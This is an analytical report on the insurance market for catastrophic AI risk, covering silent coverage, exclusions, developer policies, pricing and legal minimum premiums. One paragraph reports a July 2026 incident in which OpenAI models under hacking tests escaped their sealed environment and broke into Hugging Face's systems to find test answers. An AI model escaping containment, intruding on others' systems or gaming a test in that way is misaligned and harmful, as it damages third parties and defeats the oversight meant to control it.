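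But no such insurer came forward, and there are no competing quotes to show how widely insurers disagreed. The Price-Anderson Act also capped liability, required operators to buy cover and made them share large losses, all at the same time. With limits so low, insurers might have priced this risk carefully even without a pool. No accident has yet used up a site's private cover, so it is unknown whether the pool would keep selling at a similar price after a loss several times larger than Three Mile Island.

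## Insurance for frontier AI in 2026

AI developers have no equivalent of the pool that insures American nuclear plants. Most of the insurance that would pay for an AI failure comes from ordinary business policies that insurers wrote without AI in mind. During 2026 many insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from those policies, while a few small sellers offered separate cover. Developers hold little insurance compared with what a disaster could cost. There is no public record of insurers competing to sell a large layer of AI catastrophe cover, so the evidence on whether they would underprice it is indirect.

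### Silent coverage

Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. They place most of it in four kinds of policy: cyber, general liability, directors and officers (which pays when somebody sues a company's managers), and technology errors and omissions (which pays when a technology product or service fails a customer). They expect the exposure to spread to property damage and injuries as AI agents move into buildings, vehicles and factories.

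The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model, underwrite or price AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The report also gives the 90% figure, but takes it from Trout and colleagues, so it isn't an independent estimate. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and found that most answers were based on opinion, because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI.

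Some of these sources have a commercial interest. Trout and three of his co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and stands to gain customers when businesses worry about their existing policies. Other co-authors work for insurers, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, and according to the report, they don't all endorse every claim in it. Lockton Re makes its money by arranging reinsurance. The sources' main claim is still believable, because an insurer that doesn't ask customers about AI can't charge heavy users more.

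The 90% is a share, so it doesn't show how much insurers could owe. That amount is probably growing fast. Testudo, another seller of AI insurance, counted American lawsuits involving generative AI and found that the total grew 137% between 2024 and 2025. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are noisy, but if the pattern is right, claims are rising even as AI gets safer per use. An insurer that bases its premium on a customer's revenue, as cyber insurers usually do, would collect about the same amount each year while claims grew.

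The size of a single loss is even harder to predict. CSIS notes that Air Canada owed 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer false information, while Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over copyright.

An incident in July 2026 showed how unclear existing policies are. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the test answers. They took no customer data. A review of the incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised companies to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If it means an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. Silent coverage can therefore hurt customers as well as insurers, since a customer may learn only after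 a loss that it had no cover.

### Exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording for American policies, published exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. The exclusions took effect on January 1, 2026. In July, shortly before OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents too.

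More than 60 property and casualty insurers, including Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway, filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. W.R. Berkley's exclusion bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, it would let the insurer refuse a claim because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved, even if it wasn't.

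But the 80% figure measures how willing regulators are to allow exclusions, not how many policies now contain one. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. CSIS expects that the next round of renewals could be the first in which AI exclusions are normal.

A table by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, overstates how far insurers have withdrawn from AI risks. It pairs 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy, and marks 13 of the 112 combinations as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. Many of the excluded combinations match a risk with a kind of policy that never covered it. A company needs a separate crime policy to cover stolen money and a specialist policy to cover patent disputes, whether or not AI is involved.

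The table still lists coverage for injuries and property damage from faulty AI as available under general and product liability policies. A physical disaster, such as an attack on a power grid, would cause these kinds of harm. So ordinary policies may cover part of an AI catastrophe at no extra charge, unless their insurers have added one of the new exclusions.

Trout and colleagues consider exclusions prudent because they stop insurers from covering AI risk for free. But exclusions do this by removing the cover, so they don't help anyone find the right price.

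Competition could slow the spread of AI exclusions. Commercial insurance was getting cheaper in 2026, and an insurer that excludes AI may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Insurers may have faced the same choice over asbestos in the late 1970s. AIG's decision to hold off on using its exclusion would fit this explanation, but AIG may not be worried enough yet. If insurers keep AI in their policies to retain customers, they would knowingly be covering the risk without charging for it.

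### Policies that name AI

A few companies sell affirmative coverage, mostly to businesses that use AI or build products on it.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (since 2018) | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed standard | Pays only if accuracy or the error rate misses the target |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, invented or inaccurate output, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
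| AIUC | AI risks of businesses such as the voice company ElevenLabs | Up to $50 million per customer |
| Testudo (since January 2026) | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Claims-made |
| AXA XL (since October 2024) | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Leaves out companies that only use someone else's model |

The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026 while other insurers were filing exclusions.

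These products are tiny next to a catastrophe, since it would take 20 policies of $50 million to fill the $1 billion layer in the earlier example. They also tend to avoid the most dangerous kind of loss, in which one fault leads to claims from many customers. AXA XL's add-on, for example, doesn't cover companies that merely use ChatGPT, so a fault in ChatGPT couldn't produce claims from all of its users. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the failure of an outside model provider, at least for now. They add that insurers could enforce this exclusion only if customers kept detailed logs, because otherwise nobody could establish who was responsible for a failure.

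Armilla sells and manages policies, but the Lloyd's syndicates Chaucer and Axis Capital carry the risk. This arrangement is common in specialist insurance and lets experts in a new field sell cover without much capital of their own. It also separates the company that picks the customers from the companies that pay the claims, as was the case at Mission, Integrity and Transit Casualty when they failed in the 1980s. Whether this separation matters here depends largely on how Armilla is paid, because an agent that earns a share of the profits has much more reason to be careful than one that earns a share of the premiums.

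Sellers rarely publish their prices, but there is some evidence of what buyers would pay. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. If a company pays $50,000 a year for $10 million of cyber cover, an extra 10% is $5,000. That would pay for only one full $10 million loss every 2,000 years, even if the insurer had no expenses. Some buyers would presumably pay much more than 10%, and most AI losses would be far smaller than the limit. But an insurer that treated 10% as the going rate could easily undercharge for rare, large losses.

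China's largest property and casualty insurer, the state-controlled PICC, has begun to cover claims that AI-generated content infringed someone's copyright or likeness or damaged their reputation. In March 2026 the government issued guidelines that encourage insurance for AI and other priority technologies. A state insurer expected to speed up adoption has a reason to charge too little even if it judges the risk correctly and faces no competition. There are no published prices to show whether PICC undercharges.

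### What the developers hold

In October 2025, the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. A second person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the amount was much lower. Kevin Kalinich, an executive at Aon, said that the insurance industry didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money for lawsuits and setting up a captive insurer. CSIS reports that Anthropic has also explored a captive.

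Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, so the company paid part of it with its own money. This is poor evidence about catastrophe insurance because the authors sued over pirated books that Anthropic had allegedly used to train its models, and insurers have good reason to be wary of paying for deliberate acts. The settlement does show that a developer can face a bill several times larger than the largest reported insurance policy.

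The clearest warning from a developer is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". The industry may also lack expertise, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

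Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in such a filing, since investors could sue them for leaving one out. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic tried to buy more cover and failed. Of the two shortages it mentions, a lack of capital would force an insurer to refuse the business or charge a lot for it, while a lack of expertise might lead the insurer to refuse or to charge far too little.

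OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an equivalent warning, so most of what is known about its insurance comes from the Financial Times's anonymous sources.

Low demand may partly explain why the market is thin, though insurers usually get the blame. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026). It could pay for a $1 billion disaster more than a hundred times over, so it gains little from paying an insurer tens of millions of dollars a year to cover one. Cover for a $100 billion disaster would be far more useful, particularly as Anthropic has also committed to spend around $800 billion on computing, but nobody sells that much cover.

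Developers also reduce their exposure through contracts. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other providers offer similar terms. The main exception is for copyright and similar claims, where several developers promise to compensate customers. The caps shift most losses to the businesses that use AI, and through them to the ordinary policies that insurers are now rewriting. They don't bind people who never signed a contract, such as the victims of an AI-assisted attack, who could still sue the developer for all its assets.

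### What the quoted prices imply

Insurers mentioned prices to Trout of 6% to 10% of the limit for catastrophic AI cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and they would supply little above about $500 million. At those prices, each dollar of cover would cost at least 12 times as much as under a typical cyber policy, which costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. It would also cost more than O'Hare Airport paid for terrorism cover just after September 11 (4.6%), and about 30 times as much as nuclear operators pay (0.22%).

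As with nuclear premiums, the chance of a loss implied by these prices depends on how much of each price pays for capital and uncertainty. The table applies four pricing rules from earlier sections to an all-or-nothing layer like the one in the $1 billion example.

| If the price equals | Yearly chance implied by a 6% price | Yearly chance implied by a 10% price |
|---|---|---|
| The expected loss only | 6% (once in 17 years) | 10% (once in 10 years) |
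| 2.69 times the expected loss, as for catastrophe bonds | 2.2% (once in 45 years) | 3.7% (once in 27 years) |
| The expected loss plus 5% of the limit, as reinsurance brokers reckon | 1% (once in 100 years) | 5% (once in 20 years) |
| Nine times the expected loss, the actuaries' load for an ambiguous risk | 0.7% (once in 150 years) | 1.1% (once in 90 years) |

The implied chance ranges from 0.7% to 10%, and expenses make the calculation even less certain. If an insurer spends a quarter of the premium on expenses, a 6% price leaves 4.5%, which is less than the 5% capital charge alone. In that case, either the insurers assumed cheaper capital or 6% would have been too low.

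A price that is high enough for one level of risk could also be too low for a higher one. At the low end of the earlier range, capital costs 3% of the limit, so a 6% price would cover an expected loss of up to 3% of the limit a year. If the true annual chance of a disaster were 5%, even this unusually expensive cover would be underpriced.

The evidence for these prices is very weak. Trout doesn't name the insurers, who were describing what they might charge and may never have sold a policy at those prices. An insurer that doesn't want the business can also quote a high price as a polite refusal. Trout works for AIUC, although he says the company didn't fund this research. The figures are useful mainly as a sign that insurers who thought about catastrophic AI risk in 2025 wanted a large load for it.

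### Whether the winner's curse could apply

The winner's curse is strongest when the insurer with the lowest price takes the whole risk. In 2026, large developers are closer to the opposite case, where many insurers share the risk. If each insurer will cover only $25 million to $50 million for one AI customer, as the specialist policies suggest, a $300 million programme needs six to twelve insurers.

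In the earlier example, ten insurers disagree widely about a risk whose true chance is 1% a year. If a broker needs six of them on the same terms, the sixth-lowest estimate sets the price, typically about 1.1%. If the broker needs all ten, the highest estimate sets the price, typically 4.7%. Scarce capacity can therefore make the cover too expensive. The winner's curse would return if one or two insurers became willing to take the whole programme, or if the broker split it into small layers.

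No developer has more than one public quote, so how much insurers disagree is unknown. The range of 6% to 10% may look narrow only because insurers were repeating a customary price for unfamiliar risks. Informed people certainly disagree about the underlying danger. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Spread evenly over, say, 20 years, that would be 0.5% to 1.4% a year. Insurers wouldn't price extinction, but anyone who holds this view would presumably think smaller disasters are more likely still. Many other experts would put all these chances far lower.

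Insurers also know much less about the models than the developers do. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate the most capable models because of such restrictions and because public tests had become too easy. If all insurers rely on the same public information, they are more likely to make the same mistake and less likely to suffer the winner's curse.

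Unequal access to developers' models would be worse for the insurers that lack it. If only one insurer can test the models privately, it will quote low for the safe developers and high for the dangerous ones, so the others will mostly insure the dangerous ones. Testing can reveal differences in safety. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to make several developers' models reproduce copyrighted text. The results varied widely even though the models were about equally capable, apparently because some developers had better safeguards.

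The developer knows the most about its own risk and can choose not to insure it. A company with $131 billion doesn't need to buy $300 million of cover, so it can decline any quote that seems high for the danger it knows about. A developer that puts its chance of a disaster at 1% may refuse a premium of 6% of the cover, while one that expects 8% would accept it. Insurers call this adverse selection, and it can produce the same result as the winner's curse even when only one insurer is bidding. The effect is weaker in practice because companies also buy insurance to satisfy customers, lenders and directors. But raising the price doesn't prevent it, because the safer developers drop out first.

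Insurers could lower prices to gain data or market share. Trout and colleagues say that insurers in new specialist lines usually benefit from having private data, which gives early sellers a reason to accept some losses. But they expect this data to lose its value quickly because AI changes so fast, which weakens the incentive. The incentive is weaker still for catastrophe cover, since years without a disaster produce no claims data. An insurer might still sell a developer cheap catastrophe cover to win the developer's other business or to see its safety tests.

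### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurers could undercharge businesses that use AI even if they judge each customer's risk correctly, because one failure could affect many customers at once (accumulation risk). Three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers couldn't afford a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at the same time.

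Suppose an insurer sells AI cover to 1,000 companies, each with a limit of $25 million, and charges 0.5% of the limit a year, the top of the range for cyber insurance. It collects $125 million a year in premiums. If 300 of the customers depend on the same model, and a fault in it costs each of them $5 million, the insurer owes $1.5 billion, or 12 years of premiums. An underwriter who looked at one customer at a time would miss this risk, because a $5 million claim on a $25 million policy is ordinary.

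An insurer that left the accumulation charge out of its quotes would win more customers than a careful insurer that included it, and so would have more customers relying on the same model. It could end up with the largest concentration of risk without underestimating any individual company's risk. A reinsurer that backed several insurers could see the problem, but it would be exposed to the same fault through all of them.

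AI probably makes accumulation, where one failure causes claims on many policies at once, worse than it is in cyber insurance, because a few models now serve companies in every industry. But cyber insurers already face much the same problem. CSIS overstates the difference when it argues that a break-in at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that use the same software. NotPetya spread between companies, and CSIS itself compares a faulty AI model to the CrowdStrike outage.

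### Underpricing or withdrawal

Some researchers worry that insurers will compete too hard, and others that they will sell hardly any AI cover. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurance will follow cyber insurance, where, in CSIS's summary of their work, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of on security. Trout and colleagues call competition the main obstacle to a healthy AI insurance market. Semafor also compares AI cover with cyber cover, and says insurers lost heavily on cyber in the 2010s before they raised prices and narrowed what they covered. The American figures only partly support Semafor's account, since the serious losses came in 2020 and 2021.

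CSIS thinks insurers withdrawing cover is the greater problem. It argues that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as one they can't do, so exclusions could slow the adoption of AI. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that businesses can't wait that long for AI cover. But CSIS is mostly writing about companies that use AI, and is more worried about slow adoption than about developers taking too many risks. A developer without catastrophe insurance pays no premium for the danger it creates, and its victims may have nobody to collect from once its money runs out.

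The evidence from 2026 fits insurers withdrawing better than insurers charging too little, at least for AI developers. The largest reported policy is for $300 million or less, the prices insurers mentioned were high, and insurers are removing AI from standard policies. The evidence is more mixed for businesses that use AI, since many still have silent coverage, under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, at no extra charge.

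Cover for catastrophic AI risk could be scarce at first and underpriced later. Trout and colleagues believe that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry works together. Insuring one company for even $1 billion would take at least 20 insurers at today's highest limit, or a few willing to risk far more. Scarce capital now helps protect against underpricing, and new capital on that scale would weaken that protection. Insurers could have a few profitable years without a disaster, and rivals with lower estimates of the risk could undercut them. Cyber insurance prices followed a similar path after 2022.

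Insurers could cut their prices without charging too little. If the true chance of a disaster were 1% a year, an annual price of 10% of the cover could drop to 6%, or to 4% if capital were cheap, and still be adequate. But 0.5%, the top of the range for cyber insurance, would pay for only half of the expected claims. An insurer that copied its cyber prices for catastrophic AI cover would therefore be charging far too little unless disasters were much rarer than once in a century.

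## Minimum premiums set by law

If competition drove the price of AI catastrophe cover down towards that of cyber insurance, a government could set a price floor, a minimum that insurers must charge. California had one for workers' compensation insurance for about 80 years, and India had one for fire insurance until 2007. In both places, prices collapsed after the government removed the floor.

### How a floor differs from an adequacy rule

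Most American states already prohibit insurance rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A rate is inadequate if it is too low to pay for the coverage. The *California Insurance Code*, for example, requires workers' compensation rates to be adequate to cover an insurer's losses and expenses.

Regulators apply this test to one insurer at a time, and largely to that insurer's own figures. Suppose an insurer puts the chance of the $1 billion AI disaster at 0.3% a year, when the true rate is 1%. It could file a premium of $8 million and show that this covers its expected loss of $3 million. To reject the premium, the regulator would have to prove the estimate wrong without any past claims as evidence. The test can catch an insurer that knowingly undercharges, but not one that sincerely underestimates the risk, and because of the winner's curse, insurers that underestimate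 the risk tend to win the business. A minimum premium is the same for every insurer, so the regulator doesn't need to show that any particular one is mistaken.

### California's minimum rate law

Workers' compensation insurance pays for the medical care and lost wages of people injured at work. Nearly all employers in California must buy it or get permission to insure themselves. From 1915, a licensed rating bureau proposed minimum rates, the state's insurance commissioner approved them, and no insurer could charge less. Insurers competed instead on service and on the dividends they paid customers after a policy ended. They could pay these dividends only out of profits on California workers' compensation, so a national insurer couldn't use other income to win market share.

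RAND's *Changes Needed to Reduce Volatility in California's Workers' Compensation Insurance Market* (2009) summarizes the best account of the market, a study by the research organization RAND and Navigant Consulting. The researchers interviewed 58 people and examined eight insurance groups that failed and eight that survived. They found that the industry's underwriting margins stayed within a fairly narrow band from 1979 to 1992. The legal minimum premium had steadied insurers' profits but not what employers paid for cover. The average premium per $100 of payroll, after dividends, rose by 81% between 1983 and 1993.

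In 1993 the legislature repealed the law, effective in 1995. A state commission had reported the year before that deregulation elsewhere had not led to cutthroat competition and widespread insolvency. The average rate fell from about $4.50 per $100 of payroll in 1993 to $2.27 in 1999, according to Claims Journal's *Experts Tell CAS There Is Much Work Needed on Calif. Workers' Comp* (2003). Some of the drop was justified, because injury claims became much less frequent in the early 1990s. But from 1995 to 2000, private insurers typically charged about the officially projected cost of claims, or less. They needed roughly 20% more to pay their other expenses, although investment income could cover about that much.

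Employers paid less than the rates insurers filed with the state, because underwriters could give "schedule credits", which were discounts for safe workplaces. People in the industry told RAND that credits of 75% were not unusual. When examiners inspected Fremont, one of the largest insurers, in 1999, they found no evidence in its files to justify its credits.

The California Department of Insurance knew by 1999 that prices were too low, but until the law changed in 2002, it could force an insurer to raise them only by showing that they threatened the company's solvency. This is hard to show when claims will arrive over many years. The commissioner at the time also believed strongly in deregulation, and the department's rate staff couldn't recall ever challenging a rate for being too low. An adequacy rule depends on a regulator who wants to enforce it, and customers rarely complain about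 low prices.

Thirty-one of about 250 insurers eventually failed, most of them between 2000 and 2003. They had sold between 23% and 31% of the state's cover in the late 1990s. RAND estimated their unpaid claims at $4.9 billion, which other employers were paying through surcharges.

### How much of the damage came from the repeal

A few of the failed companies did little business in California, and two specialized in medical malpractice. But among insurance groups that got at least 60% of their premiums from California workers' compensation, 43% failed, compared with 7% of groups that got less than 20%. Medical costs were a large part of the problem in that market.

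In 1996 an appeals board decided in *Minniear* that when an insurer disputed a treatment, the judge should presume the patient's own doctor was right. Insurers could then do little to stop excessive treatment. In Safety National's *Opening Remarks from WCIRB CEO Bill Mudge*, the head of the rating bureau says this presumption did the most to drive up costs. Claims and expenses together exceeded 180% of premiums in 2000. The official projections missed the surge and were at worst about 35% too low, partly because payments on each claim had slowed down.

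A rough calculation separates the effect of this error from that of the price war. Suppose an employer's projected claims were $100 and the insurer charged $84. Superior National, another large company that failed, charged 84% of projected claims on average in 1998. If the projection was 35% below the eventual cost, the claims came to $154. Expenses and investment income roughly cancel, so the insurer was $70 short. It lost $16 of that by undercutting the projection and $54 because the projection was wrong. A minimum premium of $120, enough for projected claims and expenses, would have closed about half the gap.

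Cheap reinsurance prolonged the price war. Life insurers with little experience of workers' compensation began to reinsure it in the mid-1990s, often for half the usual price or less. Under one contract, Fremont bore only the first $50,000 of each loss, down from as much as $1 million. According to people familiar with Fremont's collapse, it began to price policies as if no claim could cost more than $50,000. Superior passed all the premiums and claims on its larger policies for the rest of 1998 to a reinsurer and received a 34% commission, far more than it spent on selling them.

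These reinsurers seem to have suffered the winner's curse, since the newcomers who knew least about the risk took it on at the lowest price. When the losses appeared, the reinsurers delayed payment or went to arbitration, and the insurers had to cover them themselves. Fremont and Superior had weak incentives to stay solvent because they kept so little of the risk and a state guarantee fund paid workers in full even if the insurer failed. The old minimum premium would have stopped them from passing the cheap reinsurance on to customers as lower premiums, though it did not apply to the reinsurance contracts.

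The repeal therefore made the failures worse but probably didn't cause most of the shortfall. RAND also found that the eight failed groups had generally charged less and grown faster than the eight survivors, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

### The State Compensation Insurance Fund

California also has a public insurer, the State Compensation Insurance Fund, which competes with private companies and must accept almost any employer they turn away. As private insurers failed, its share of premiums rose from 22% in 1999 to 53% in 2003. By 2006 it was back to about 20%.

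According to State Fund's *1990s*, the Fund kept its rates adequate while private rivals cut theirs below cost. RAND's figures support this only for small employers. Between 1998 and 2001, the Fund charged less than projected claims on policies worth $20,000 or more a year. The number of its policies worth at least $250,000 rose from 206 in 1999 to 5,793 in 2003. The Fund's share may have grown because it took on customers of failed insurers, but some private insurers said they would have taken these customers at higher prices. RAND's researchers concluded that the Fund did not start the price war but joined it and helped prolong it. A public insurer that sold AI catastrophe cover might likewise charge too little, even without shareholders to satisfy.

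RAND nevertheless advised against bringing the floor back. Insurers can get around price rules through discounts that outsiders can't easily check, and the department was under pressure to protect employers from high prices, not low ones. RAND preferred stronger solvency rules. It also wanted the state to publish the rating bureau's confidential comparison of each insurer's prices with its projected claims, and to set up a way to report excessively low prices.

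Events after 2002 support their caution. The legislature reformed the system, medical costs dropped, and the projections became far too high, at one point by nearly 100%. A minimum premium based on those projections would have made employers pay almost twice what their cover was worth.

### India's fire tariff

India fixed fire insurance prices by law until 2007. Before these tariffs ended, the newspaper Business Standard reported that rates for the kinds of insurance they covered had not been revised for many years, and that profits on fire cover were subsidizing group health insurance. It also reported a forecast that fire premiums would fall by about 30%, but they fell much further. A year after the tariffs ended, Business Today's *Insurance rates nosedive* (2008) put the average drop in property and engineering insurance at 50%, and slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society in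 2009 put the drop for fire at 60% to 70%.

The tariff had been too high, but the cuts went too far. The slides show a fire loss ratio of about 59% before the reform. If claims stayed the same, insurers could have cut prices by about 40% before claims used up the whole premium. Cuts of 60% to 70% would eventually push the loss ratio to between 146% and 195%. By 2019, claims in eight industries, including chemicals and textiles, were more than twice the premiums, according to Sinha and Jyoti's *Impact of GIC Re Treaty Circular on The Fire Insurance Market*. Some insurers were discounting the old tariff by up to 99%.

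After the law stopped setting minimum premiums, GIC Re, the national reinsurer, announced in February 2019 that it would reinsure fire policies in those industries only if insurers charged at least the average claims cost calculated by an industry data bureau, plus amounts for natural disasters and expenses. The drug company Wockhardt's premium rose from 13.2 million rupees to 58.3 million. Wockhardt and other companies sued, but the Delhi High Court held that GIC Re could choose its own terms. Insurers together collected 51% more in fire premiums in April 2019 than in April 2018.

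This kind of floor needs no legislation, but it lasts only as long as reinsurers insist on it. At the end of 2024, when insurers were about to withdraw discounts again, a broker told Business Standard's *Fire, engineering insurance premiums likely to move up by 60% in 2025* (2024) that some customers would pay up to 60% more. But between April and July 2026, fire premiums were 28.5% lower than a year earlier, which Business Standard's *General insurers may revise fire premiums as discounts weigh on profits* (2026) attributes to steep discounts and plentiful reinsurance. Prices rose only after floods in Gujarat. Business Standard's *Property insurance rates up as insurers cut discounts after Gujarat floods* (2026) quotes one insurer as saying that its rates were rising by 25% to 30%, mainly through smaller discounts. An AI insurance market without disasters would have no comparable event to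 end the discounting.

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No. 11 of 2007* (2007) describes an insurer that lost 90.9 million rupees of premium by charging less than the legal tariff. The insurer said it had sold a package policy at rates driven by reinsurance. The auditor rejected this defence because the customer was not a "Mega Risk", which implies that the very largest risks could be exempt from the tariff. An AI developer buying a $1 billion layer would be an obvious candidate for such an exemption.

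### A floor under the $1 billion layer

A regulator could require every insurer of the $1 billion layer to charge as if the yearly chance of disaster were at least some official figure. The minimum premium would also depend on how much the regulator included for the cost of capital.

| Official yearly chance | Floor covers expected loss only | Floor is 2.69 times expected loss | Floor is expected loss plus 5% of the limit |
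|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $3 million | $8 million | $53 million |
| 1% (the true rate) | $10 million | $27 million | $60 million |
| 5% | $50 million | $135 million | $100 million |

In the earlier case of ten bidders who disagree widely, with the catastrophe-bond multiple of 2.69 and no floor, the winner charges $6.8 million on average for a risk with an expected loss of $10 million. A floor based on 0.3% raises the average to about $9 million, which is still less than the expected loss. It would also make the low price look officially approved.

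If the regulator picks the true rate of 1%, the floor is $27 million. At least one of the ten insurers would almost always have quoted less, so the policy sells at the floor, which is the right price. Some of the winner's curse remains, since the insurers willing to cover the risk at $27 million are the roughly half with the lower estimates. The one that sells the policy charges enough, but may still hold too little capital because it underestimates the danger.

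A minimum premium based on 5% would be $135 million a year, five times what the risk to the insurer justifies. A developer as rich as Anthropic could go without insurance. If the law made cover compulsory, the developer would overpay by at least $100 million a year. This isn't obviously bad for safety, because even $135 million is far below the $1 billion a year of expected harm in the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster. But a tax would discourage dangerous work just as well without enriching insurers.

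For a very rare event, the charge for capital can matter more than the probability. If capital costs 5% of the limit, the right premium is $60 million. A floor that included this charge but assumed a probability of 0.3% would be $7 million too low, while one that used the right probability and the multiple would be $33 million too low. The regulator would also have to revise the floor whenever the cost of capital changed.

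Insurers mentioned prices to Trout of 6% to 10% of the limit, or $60 million to $100 million for this layer. Most of the floors in the table are no higher than that, so they would matter only if competition later drove prices down.

### Who would set it

California's rating bureau had claims data from hundreds of thousands of employers, but its projections still ranged from 35% too low to nearly 100% too high. India's data bureau also worked from previous years' claims. Neither method could produce a rate for an AI disaster that hasn't happened.

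A regulator could ask insurers for sealed estimates and use the median to set the minimum premium. This would keep the lowest estimate from setting the price, and the regulator wouldn't need to know the true rate. With ten independent estimates spread as widely as in the example, the lowest is typically 0.21%, while the median would fall between about 0.7% and 1.5% roughly two thirds of the time. If the insurers rely on the same model or the same experts, with a correlation of 0.75 between their estimates, the range for the median widens to between 0.4% and 2.4%.

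Insurers might also give answers that are too high, since a high floor would be profitable for whoever won the business. Politicians would often want a lower one. In July 2026 California's workers' compensation rating bureau asked for a 10.4% rise in the projected claims rate, which has been only advisory since 1995. The insurance commissioner adopted a 6.6% rise (California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara takes action to maintain stable workers' compensation market* (2026)). The department's own actuaries supported the lower figure, so it may well be the better one. But in a similar dispute over an AI floor, there would be no claims data to check either side's figure against.

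### Ways around a floor

A minimum premium that applied only to insurers licensed in a state would miss many likely sellers of AI cover. Surplus lines insurers, which take on unusual risks that licensed insurers tend to decline, are generally exempt from state rules on rates. Federal law lets large companies buy from them without first seeking cover from licensed insurers. Lloyd's syndicates sell much of their American cover as surplus lines. A developer could also buy cover directly from an insurer abroad.

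Captives raise a different problem, because a developer that pays a high premium to its own insurer hasn't spent anything. Suppose a licensed insurer charges the $27 million floor, then reinsures 95% of the risk with the developer's captive for 95% of the premium. The developer gets $25.7 million back, and the outside insurer bears only 5% of the risk. A rule that counted only reinsurance from independent companies would prevent this, but regulators would then have to examine reinsurance contracts, which they had trouble with in California.

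It would be easier to put the duty on the buyer by requiring developers to carry insurance priced at or above the legal minimum, wherever the insurer is based. Without compulsory insurance, a national minimum would mostly push developers towards foreign insurers, captives (insurers they own themselves) or no insurance.

Insurers that obey the legal minimum can still compete in other ways. If an insurer thinks $8 million a year is enough and the law makes it charge $27 million, it has $19 million a year to spend on winning the customer. It could pay the broker a larger commission, discount the property insurance on the developer's data centers, or return most of the premium as a dividend. In California, insurers typically paid dividends about 18 months after a policy began, which made some sense because many of the claims had arrived by then. A catastrophe layer would almost always show a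 profit after 18 months, so dividends would quickly cancel the minimum. American Nuclear Insurers' practice of holding premiums for ten years before refunding them would weaken the minimum less, though ten years is still short for a disaster expected once a century.

Looser policy wording is the most dangerous form of this competition, because it adds risk while the price stays the same. If an insurer removed an exclusion that had kept out half of the possible losses, the layer's expected loss would double from $10 million to $20 million. At the multiple of 2.69, the premium should then be $54 million, twice the $27 million floor. California largely avoided this problem because state law defined the benefits that every workers' compensation policy had to pay. AI policies have no standard wording, so a regulator would need to write it before a minimum price could do much to prevent underpricing.

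Some of the competition under a minimum premium would be useful. Insurers that can't cut prices might try to attract developers by testing their models or helping them respond to incidents. Developers could then get better service for the same premium, as California employers did when insurers competed on service.

### Whether a floor would help

The main argument for a minimum premium is that it keeps the most optimistic insurer from setting everyone's price. Careful insurers could then charge enough without losing customers, which the careful insurer in the British actuaries' simulation could not do. A minimum matters most where insurers can't use claims to correct their prices, but regulators also have the least information there.

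Economists usually oppose controls on insurance prices. Grace (2025), in *Price Regulation and Its Effects on Insurance Markets*, a report published by an American insurers' trade association, argues that failures in competitive markets tend to be brief and to correct themselves. His case studies are mostly about states that held home and car insurance prices too low, so they are weak evidence about minimum premiums. He also notes that governments used to limit the interest banks paid on savings, so that banks wouldn't take bigger risks to compete for depositors. This example supports minimum premiums, which have the same purpose. The self-correction he describes also depends on insurers suffering losses, and losses from an AI catastrophe may take a century to arrive.

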